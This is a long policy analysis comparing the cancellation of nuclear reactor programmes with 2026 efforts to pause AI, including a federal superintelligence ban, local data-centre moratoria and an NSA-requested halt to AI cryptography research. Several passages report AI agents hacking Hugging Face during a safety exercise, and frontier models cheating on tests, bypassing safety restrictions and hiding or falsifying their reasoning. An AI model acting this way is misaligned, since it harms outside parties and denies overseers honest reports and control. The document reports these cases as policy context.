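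"Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said, according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Axios judged that even if the bill failed, it would show that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. On this view, the bill is partly symbolic, and its sponsors gain something from introducing it even if it never passes. This fits the language of their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), which calls the companies' leaders "AI oligarchs" building "machines humans cannot control".

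A bill with little chance of passing still gives campaigners a text to organise around and improve, and it can make milder proposals look moderate. Casar's narrower bill may be an early example, since he was looking for Republican votes within two months. But a sponsor who expects defeat has less reason to draft carefully, which may be why the list of precursor traits covers so much.

Opponents use symbols as well. Reason mocked the idea that saving humanity "naturally" requires a new Cabinet department, a joke that appeals to readers who dislike big government, whatever they think of AI. At the United Nations, Trump proposed dropping the word "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake" and calling the technology "superintelligence", turning a word that Sanders wants Americans to fear into a name for national success.

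### Safety research during a pause

A pause could also stop some of the work that makes AI safer. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that people learn to control models through repeated experiments on the best ones, and that a pause would leave them with only theory and weaker models. Belrose also warned of a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause, because chips would keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them for larger models.

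Supporters of a pause answer that researchers already have more to study than they can manage. The 2023 letter proposed that laboratories use the six months to write shared safety rules, and turn their research towards making existing systems more reliable and easier to understand. Marcus thought a temporary pause might have to last until people had much better ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Cerón Uribe works on safety at a company with frontier models but supported the bill, so not all safety researchers believe they need ever larger models.

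The Hugging Face incident supports both positions. OpenAI's safety exercise taught it something about coordinated deception that it probably would not have learned from a small model. But the exercise also led to an attack on another company. If testing frontier models can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, researchers have a reason to understand current models before training new ones.

An example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that superintelligence is three years away and that safety researchers get one year's worth of work done each year. A four-year pause during which they work at half speed adds two years' worth, so they finish five years' worth before superintelligence arrives instead of three. The pause helps, even though working at half speed is a serious loss. Now suppose Belrose is right about the jump, and better chips shrink the three years remaining after the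 pause to one. The total is then three years' worth, the same as without a pause. If the last year before superintelligence is the most useful for research, the pause does harm.

The harm to safety research would depend largely on how Congress wrote the law. EBR-II needed operators, fuel and coolant for as long as experiments continued, but a trained model is a file that a company can store for almost nothing and use again. A pause that covered only new training would leave researchers with every existing model. In that respect, Sanders's pause would do less damage to safety research than closing EBR-II did to research on reactor fuel.

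The ban on precursor traits is a bigger threat to this work. It covers possession, and safety researchers most need to examine the models that can deceive people or hack into computers. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no exemption for safety research. Without one, a laboratory that kept such a model to learn why it deceived people would be breaking the law.

Congress could add an exemption, but it would be hard to police. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could describe much of its ordinary training as safety work. In the 1990s, senators repeatedly let Argonne use money meant for closing EBR-II to keep it running. To prevent something similar, a department could let outside scientists study the banned models on secure government computers and forbid anyone to train new ones there. Research on existing models could then continue,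 but Belrose's objection would remain, because nobody could test whether the findings still applied to a more capable system.

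## Moratoria on building data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. Most people will never see a training run, but people who live near a data centre can see the building and often hear it, which gives opponents something definite to object to, as a reactor did. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

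Senator Sanders's bill of March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres across the country until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), a briefing for developers by the law firm WilmerHale. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a copy of the bill in the House on 24 June. The bill would halt construction as a means of controlling AI, whereas most state and local moratoria have a different aim.

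### What passed and what failed

State moratorium bills have mostly stalled. In March, MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 14 bills in 11 states, with sponsors from both parties, and none had passed a chamber. A South Dakota committee tabled one bill, and Michigan's Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, opposed any attempt to block data centres, as Kiowa County Press reported in *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026).

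Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers* (2026) reports that Mills supported a temporary pause and would have signed one that exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay. New York's legislature passed a moratorium in June, and the governor replaced it with a narrower one.

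Local governments have been much readier to act, though nobody has a reliable total. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 moratoria in 30 states up to April, but that includes pauses on renewable energy and battery storage. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods's *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) put the number of local governments with bans or restrictions at more than 100. A month later, *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 jurisdictions for GatherGov, a company that extracts data from records of local meetings. The number certainly grew over the summer, but most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each tracker counts. A firmer figure is Georgia Tech's count of almost 40 local governments in Georgia, cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

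The table gives some examples from Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*; S&P Global (2026); Jones (2026), *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium*; and Cornfield (2026), *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*.

| Place | Length of pause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 18 months | Passed unanimously in summer 2026 |
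| Marshalltown, Iowa | 4 months | Passed in August; council still debating permanent rules in November |
| Durham County, North Carolina | 9 months | Passed on 24 August |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 18 months | Failed on a 6–6 tie |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135 days | Passed 7–5 on 20 October |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Until 30 June 2027 | Existing pause extended 5–0 on 9 November |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | 12 months | Passed in November |

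Bommarito found that most moratoria last six to 12 months, so many of those from 2025 will have expired by now unless a council extended them. According to WilmerHale, local governments often let a pause lapse or rescind it once they have written permanent rules on matters such as noise and water.

Voters have been even less divided than councils. Greenwood cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, of the local measures on data centres that voters had decided in 2026 by the day after the November elections. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47.

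### New York's pause

The New York bill passed on 4 June by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). It would have put a one-year stop on permits for data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts and required utilities to treat large data centres as a separate class of customer.

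Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat who was running for re-election, had earlier said that municipalities should decide. Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). On 14 July she signed an executive order instead. For up to a year, the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, unless the developer had already completed its application. Meanwhile, officials will study the effects on power, water and air, and write guidance on what communities should ask of developers, such as local hiring and money for childcare.

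Hochul gave practical reasons for the order. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said at the signing, and she also mentioned water and noise (King, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). According to the order, projects needing nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026). That is about 18 times the capacity of all data centres operating in the New York and New Jersey market at the end of 2025, although developers often apply in several places and build in one.

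The exemptions cover facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that they also cover Empire AI, a consortium that provides universities with computers for AI research, which suggests that the governor was not trying to stop AI.

Hochul had not yet signed or vetoed the legislature's stricter bill in September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). Lawyers at Hodgson Russ expected her to veto it by the end of the year.

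### How developers responded

In *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond advised companies to consider whether to change their schedules or locations.

On 12 May, after hours of hostile testimony, the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, outside Dallas, approved a one-year pause on new data centres and energy storage. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that several builders had approached the county in the preceding weeks, and that Commissioner Jim Holcomb cited fears for its water supplies and quality of life. RCM Hill, a developer, sued in federal court for $100 million in damages, arguing that Texas counties generally have no power over zoning. Two weeks after adopting the pause, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind it and introduced a checklist for developers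 instead. WilmerHale reports that the company then dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees.

In another suit, ECO TIP West says it relied on a permit confirming that it could build a 750-megawatt data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, and spent more than $11 million on the project before the county imposed a moratorium. The $11 million is a sunk cost, but the law sometimes protects people who spend money because a government told them they could build. German courts protected some of the nuclear companies' investments on similar grounds.

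Some developers withdrew their projects without a court case. Energy Storage Solutions gave up a $19.2 billion project in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, after talk of a two-year moratorium, according to TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026). Investors also had concerns, so the moratorium may not have been the main reason. In Citrus County, Florida, a developer withdrew a pending project even though officials had paused only future ones, as Espy (2026) reported in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*.

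### Jobs and taxes against power bills

Opponents of the moratoria talk mostly about jobs. Mark McManus, who leads a union of plumbers and pipefitters, said of New York's pause, "It kills good-paying union jobs," according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Technology companies add that blocking data centres helps China. On the other side, NY Renews, a coalition of environmental and community groups, argued that data centres raise bills, use fresh water, pollute the air and threaten jobs.

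The complaint about electricity bills depends on who pays for the grid. A utility may have to build power lines and substations for a large new customer, and if it spreads the cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. If the work costs $1 billion and two million households pay for all of it over 20 years, each pays $25 a year before interest. If the data centre pays instead, the state doesn't need to stop construction to address this complaint. New York's bill tried to make data centres pay through its separate class of customer.

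Officials responded to arguments about economic costs when those costs were specific and local. Mills vetoed an entire bill over one project in Jay, because the town had struggled since its mill closed. Hill County backed down when a developer named a sum that the county might have to pay. Hochul raised the legislature's threshold and included jobs and wages among the matters that developers and communities should negotiate. Officials responded much less to the argument about China, probably because county commissioners have no influence over the race with China and wouldn't gain votes by winning it.

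In November, Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, adopted a 12-month pause on new data centres. Its more than 250 existing ones have made it one of the richest counties in the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. Supervisor Juli Briskman, who proposed the pause, acknowledged their importance to the local economy but objected to their "unchecked sprawl", as W.Media reported in *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). The supervisors had voted 6–1 in July to study the idea, although the county attorney told them that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). In October, after opposition from residents and elected officials, Amazon dropped a plan for data centres on a former university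 campus in the county, as Alnwick (2026) reported in *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*.

Loudoun can afford this more easily than Jay could because its existing data centres will still pay taxes. The county gives up only further growth, while Jay would have lost its replacement for the mill. Stopping an unbuilt data centre also involves little termination cost, unlike closing EBR-II.

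### Whether the data centre stands for AI

The written reasons for these moratoria are nearly all local. Greenwood's list of the reasons in a draft Memphis law includes electricity demand, backup generators, water, traffic, vibration, noise and air quality, but not the dangers of AI. Hill County paused battery storage in the same vote, and Bommarito's inventory shows that councils also use moratoria against wind and solar farms. The earliest data-centre moratoria in the inventory, in Washington State in 2018, targeted cryptocurrency mining.

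These texts may understate how much people dislike AI, however. A council that pauses building needs reasons a court will accept, and courts accept concerns about noise and water more readily than fear of superintelligence. A commissioner who worried mainly about AI would therefore still have good reason to talk about water. In California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data centre is challenging Imperial County's moratorium, arguing that an emergency ordinance requires a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. In July the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it was preventing.

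The ban in Boise, Idaho, is a better candidate for a symbolic moratorium. The city council approved it on 10 November, a week after the elections, when the city had no applications for new "mega data centers". Mayor Lauren McLean said that they "don't belong anywhere in Idaho". The vote was partly a statement, but it could also spare the city a lawsuit like Chatham County's by discouraging developers from applying before they have spent millions.

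Residents' public statements also suggest that they object to the building itself. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. Most of these opponents would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. Relocation would not satisfy someone who supports Sanders's bill because of what the computers might produce. The two groups can vote together, as environmentalists and conservatives did against Clinch River, but a quieter data centre that paid for its own power lines would probably divide them.

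### The effect on frontier training

A local moratorium does little to stop frontier training, because training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A chatbot responds faster when its computers are near its users, but a training run has no users waiting for responses. New York has also never been a main destination for the largest data centres. Inside Climate News reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia.

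New York's limit also allows substantial training. An Nvidia H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site just under 50 megawatts could run about 36,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10^25 operations, the threshold for the pause in Sanders's superintelligence bill, in about eight days. A run a hundred times larger would take more than two years, so a company at the frontier would need a bigger site, newer chips or several linked sites.

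Moving still takes time. Suppose a company plans five equal sites and a moratorium delays one by a year. During that year, the company has a fifth less computing power than planned. If it expected its computing power to grow fourfold annually, it would reach any given level about two months late. The delay grows if other places also refuse the site, and Texas, the obvious alternative, has become less certain. Huff (2026) reports in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* that Diode Ventures cancelled a data centre in east Texas because Governor Greg Abbott had taken a tougher line on rural projects.

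Local opposition has blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of data centre projects, according to McGuireWoods. That figure was already circulating in 2025, so it is probably too low now. But Nvidia sells about that much to data centres in two months, and some of the delayed projects will go ahead later or in another county.

A national moratorium would stop companies from building in another county instead, though they could still build abroad. They could also put newer chips in their existing buildings. If the new chips do twice as much computing with the same electricity, a data centre doubles its capacity without expanding. A company could also use more of its existing computers for training and fewer for serving customers. How much a construction freeze would slow frontier training depends on how fast chips improve. The freeze would hurt companies with few data centres more than those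 with many.

The permanent rules that follow a local pause may outlast the delay, but they are unlikely to deter frontier companies. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a training run and the rules raise electricity prices by half, the run costs 5 per cent more.

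## AI companies asked, or choosing, to hold back

In late 2026, according to people familiar with the matter, three leading AI companies paused their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. No law required the pause, but the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, had asked for it. Meanwhile, employees at two of the companies were debating whether to stop training more powerful models altogether.

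### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to a summary of its account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. A few days later, Reuters reported that Google had paused too (reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google's cryptography research had stopped in November.

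These sources were all anonymous, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says it is unclear whether every company had complied. But *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* (The Information) separately reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (Free Press Journal) reports that the company warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

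The companies themselves had alarmed the government. VandeHei writes that since the summer they had been telling officials about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not announce a pause or mention the request. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to replace the cryptography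 in their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

This doesn't contradict the reports of a pause, since a company can restrict access to old findings and also stop looking for new ones. But the companies also approvingly cited an argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. If their own research had been stopped for weeks, they were probably complying with a request they only partly agreed with.

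### How the HAWK attack protected people

In July Anthropic had shown why it wanted to do this research. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Computers use digital signatures to prove, for example, that a bank's website really is the bank's. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge most of the signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for more schemes that would resist one. HAWK was a candidate and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

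Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a weakness in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, after about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before and used it to shorten the search for a secret key.

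For a small version of HAWK, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys were still impractical to attack, but users would have had to double the size of their keys to get the security they had expected, and HAWK's main attraction was its compactness and efficiency. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

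Nobody was using HAWK yet, so discovering the attack protected everyone who might later have relied on it. If banks and browsers had already adopted HAWK, the same research could have let criminals forge signatures until everyone had switched to something else.

Even proving that such a weakness exists can be dangerous. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like this one is easy to verify, because its discoverers can send people the code and let them check that it recovers keys and signs messages. If the system were in use, everyone who received the code could also attack it. In July Anthropic asked, without answering, what researchers should do if a model found such a flaw in a system people already relied on, and by December it needed an answer.

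The IFR raised a similar problem with plutonium, but Argonne could reply that anyone who wanted a bomb would first have to purify the material. A working attack on a signature scheme may be usable as it is.

### Whether the pause makes encryption safer

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a winner of the Turing Award, wrote the argument that the companies cited. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination with national security agencies and thought researchers should be careful about what they disclose. But she opposed slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption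 products, which the article discloses.)

The security expert Christopher Soghoian was blunter, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Large companies and independent experts also insisted that controls on research would harm national security, according to Geller (2026) in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

A pause probably can't prevent a discovery forever, but a delay could still help if defenders use it well. Suppose companies need 12 months to replace a weak system once they know about the flaw, and a foreign laboratory would find the flaw three months after an American one that doesn't pause. If the American laboratory keeps working, warns companies immediately and keeps the details secret, people are exposed for nine months. If it pauses for two months, the warning comes two months later and they are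 exposed for 11. If it keeps working but a spy steals the finding at once, they are exposed for 12.

On these invented numbers, a two-month pause is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above two in three and the laboratory uses the pause to make theft impossible. A pause in which nobody improves security just delays the warning. The joint statement is somewhat reassuring because the companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models.

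The case for pausing also depends on which cryptography the researchers are attacking. The NSA has already urged a faster move to post-quantum systems, which use different mathematics. Another flaw in the old systems would mainly give defenders more reason to follow that advice, but it could be very useful to an attacker. Defenders most need to find flaws in the new systems, before everyone depends on them. Green made a similar point in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding weaknesses because engineers are in the middle of replacing the old algorithms. A pause on all cryptography research would stop the most useful work as well as the most dangerous.

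It isn't clear that the pause went that far. Anthropic had reportedly been holding back since October, but on 30 November it published research on lattices, which underlie some of the new systems. It may have finished that work before the pause began.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to AI models in general, and nobody has reported that the companies stopped improving those, so the two figures don't show that the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. The pause could have used up that much of a lead in code-breaking only if Chinese laboratories were working on the same problems and were also 90 days behind on them.

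By 7 December neither the NSA nor the companies had announced an end date or a condition for restarting, so this was closer to a halt than a pause. The NSA was considering rules under which some of the work might resume. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, and the agency would see any important finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules could break up research teams, because AI companies employ many foreigners. One source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

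Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking, which he called a "huge national security issue". But he and the other executives may not have felt entirely free to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration had already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The companies could also stop without losing many customers, because breaking encryption is not a product they sell.

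### Models that staff do not want to release

Stopping the training of frontier models would cost the companies far more, because they sell new models. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

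According to the sources, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on those tests, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions. The sources also said that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version of it. If both reports are accurate, good test scores and innocent-looking explanations are weak evidence that a model is safe.

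Two dozen people may not represent companies with thousands of employees, and Mills does not say how many of them want to stop. Some staff thought researchers could fix the problems, although nobody had yet found a technical solution for the most advanced models. Others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps while selling narrower products based on them for science or business.

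Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but does little about a model that its own developers cannot control. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. Keeping models internal would also leave a few companies with much better tools than anyone else, which they could use to build still more powerful models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company said it would stop training.

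Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that both companies had been preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares were listed on the Nasdaq five days before Mills's article appeared, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson's *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). A chief executive who stopped training soon after selling investors a stake in the company's growth would have to justify the decision to them. But the same companies do sometimes hold things back. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities in that area.

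### What mothballing an AI model would mean

Storing a model is much easier than mothballing a reactor. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters. Two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up four terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The company would also keep the software and instructions needed to run the model. Developers also save copies during training, so they can interrupt a run and continue it later. With the right computers available, they could have a stored model working again within hours or days. Restarting EBR-II would have been much harder once Argonne had removed its fuel and drained its sodium.

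Leaving the computers idle would cost more. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier for an Nvidia H100, a company with 100,000 of these chips would lose $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. It could avoid most of that loss by using them to run existing models for customers. The chips would go out of date during a long stop, as they would if the company kept training.

The staff of a company that held back could go on studying its existing models, as long as the company paid them and rivals did not hire them away. An AI company most resembles the IFR in its dependence on these people. It can store a model indefinitely, but if they leave, it can lose their knowledge of why one training run failed and another worked.

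The company would also lose ground to competitors. If it were three months ahead and stopped for a year while others continued at the same pace, it would restart nine months behind. Customers would have little reason to leave in the first few weeks, but more as time passed. If every company stopped together, each would keep its position, which may be why Altman strongly endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

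A stored model still needs guarding, as used reactor fuel does. Fuel is heavy and radioactive, and someone will probably notice if it is stolen. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. Mothballing or deleting the model would prevent the company's own copy from doing harm, but would do nothing about a stolen one.

Till argued that stopping the Integral Fast Reactor would cost as much as finishing it. No AI company could argue the same about a model, because shutting one down costs so little. A company that objected to stopping would have to argue about what it would lose to others.

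### Whether any of the reasons were symbolic

The people who wanted to hold back gave practical reasons. Intelligence officials feared theft, OpenAI feared breaking the internet's security, and employees at both companies feared models they could not control. These fears are predictions about what would happen if the work continued, and people can dispute them with evidence.

The best evidence that the NSA's request was not symbolic is that the agency made it in private, where it could not influence others by example. Carter, in contrast, wanted other countries to see the United States give up reprocessing.

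The public statements that followed were partly symbolic. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to American commercial leadership and national security. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that federal agencies referred to "American SI companies", using the initials of super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. But these were choices about how to present the discoveries, and nobody offered them as reasons to stop the research.

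A symbolic reason would matter more if one company publicly stopped training on its own. Its rivals would continue, so stopping might directly reduce the danger only slightly, and much of the reason to do it would be the hope that other companies and governments would follow.

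## When arguments about cost lose

Till argued in 1994 that closing the IFR would save nothing, but Congress closed it anyway. In 1977, Carter had warned that finishing Clinch River would cost taxpayers another $1.4 billion, but Congress kept funding it for six more years. So arguments about cost can fail whether they favour continuing a project or stopping it.

The table compares the IFR and Clinch River with Germany's phase-out and the three current disputes over AI. Only the two reactors had work left to finish at public expense. For the other four cases, the cost row shows what someone would lose by stopping.

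| | IFR | Clinch River | German reactors | Ban on superintelligence | Data-centre moratoria | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Federal government | Federal government, with a fixed share from utilities | Electricity companies | AI companies and investors | Developers and AI companies | AI companies |
| Who could stop it | Congress, by leaving out the money | Congress, by leaving out the money | Parliament, by law | Congress and the president, by law | Councils, counties and states | The companies, at the NSA's request |
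| Extra cost of finishing, or loss from stopping | Nothing to about $100 million, by supporters' estimates | At least $1.8 billion (1981) | €3 billion to €8 billion a year | No reliable estimate | Jobs and taxes, mostly local | About two months of one company's research |
| Who benefited, and where | Almost 2,000 staff, mainly in Illinois and Idaho | Contractors and Tennessee | Four large companies; people who would have breathed less coal smoke | Investors, and over a billion users worldwide | Building workers and local taxpayers | Everyone who relies on encryption |
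| Recent accident | None; Chernobyl was eight years earlier | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Fukushima, 2011 | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | None | None |
| Visible object | A small reactor few people knew of | A building site from 1982 | 17 reactors | None | Large, noisy buildings | None |
| Rival abroad | Countries that reprocessed | France and West Germany | Little discussed | China | China, with little effect on councils | China |
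| Stated reason | Savings and plutonium | Plutonium in 1977, cost by 1983 | Risk of an accident | Danger to humanity | Power bills, water and noise | Theft and misuse of the findings |
| Outcome | Ended in 1994 | Funded until 1983, then ended | Last three closed in 2023 | Not passed | Common locally, none nationally | Reportedly paused, with no end date |

### When cost persuades and when it does not

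The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to what Congress did. Congress took longer to end Clinch River than the IFR, although ending Clinch River would have saved far more. Two smaller reactor programmes that came up for a vote soon afterwards are more informative.

One was the Advanced Light Water Reactor programme, which was developing standard versions of the ordinary water-cooled reactor. In July 1996 Senator John McCain proposed cutting its last $22 million. According to the Congressional Record (1996), Johnston, who had defended the IFR, replied that ending the programme would cost more than finishing it, an argument he called "unanswerable". He cited a letter from Terry Lash, the official who had defended closing the IFR. Cancelling would also have cost the government about $125 million in repayments that the manufacturers owed on future sales. McCain's proposal failed in the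 Senate by 45 votes to 53, according to AIP, and a similar one failed in the House by 198 to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters.

Till had made much the same argument two years earlier and lost. The water-cooled programme had several advantages over his. It was in the last of its five years and 90 per cent complete. General Electric had already sold two of the reactors to Taiwan. Private companies had paid about $444 million of the $713 million total. (Senator Pete Domenici told his colleagues that industry had contributed $3.50 for every federal dollar, but his own totals give about $1.65.) The design did not depend on recycling plutonium, so the administration did not object to it.

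The private money probably mattered less than one might think. General Atomics had spent $1 billion of its own developing the gas-cooled reactor, as much as the government had, according to a company executive quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1995). The Senate still voted 62 to 38 in August 1995 to end the project. This saved only $5 million at first, because the bill had $12 million to continue the work and the amendment left $7 million to shut it down, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1995 Scorecard Vote* (1995). But the reactor had been in development since the 1960s, and the vote did not concern a final year of work.

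Legislators therefore seem to accept the argument that finishing a project is cheap if completion is near, they believe the project will end then, and they don't object to what it produces. At Clinch River, completion was expected to be seven years away for over a decade. The IFR's opponents didn't want what it would produce and didn't trust its supporters to stop once it was finished.

The programme to treat EBR-II's used fuel survived, even though it had an awkward product and no believable end date, because the Department of Energy had promised Idaho that it would remove the fuel. A legal obligation can apparently sustain a programme that would struggle to win a vote on its merits.

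Arguments about cost also do badly when the people harmed have little say or don't notice the harm. American taxpayers each lost only a few dollars on Clinch River, while the reactor's supporters had a lot to gain. Sokolski says that most members of the House had received public works for their districts for supporting it, and feared losing them if they changed sides. If so, the bargains had failed by December 1982, when the House turned against the reactor. In Germany, few people connected a death from air pollution with a closed reactor. By contrast, Hill County's commissioners backed down soon after a developer sued them for $100 million.

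AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) describes how people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely credit them when it goes well or blame them for blocking something useful. Merkel faced similar incentives as a politician. Voters would have blamed her for a nuclear meltdown in Germany, but almost nobody held her responsible for coal smoke.

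General Atomics lost by 24 votes even though it knew what it stood to lose and had every reason to say so. A concentrated loss gives those who bear it a motive to fight, but they also need enough allies to win.

A project's survival depends largely on what happens if politicians can't agree. The IFR needed a new appropriation every year, so it ended when the House refused to give way in conference. Carter, by contrast, could delay Clinch River but not end it. The delay also made stopping more expensive. In 1979 GAO estimated the government's remaining commitment at $152 million to $350 million if Congress closed the project that year. Two years later, both figures had risen by more than $70 million. A council that pauses a data centre before anyone has dug the foundations avoids most of the cost of stopping late.

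Germany shows that a legislature can also stop something that would otherwise continue. But Germany had an earlier nuclear exit law to return to, a large protest movement and a recent disaster. American supporters of an AI ban don't yet have a comparable law or movement.

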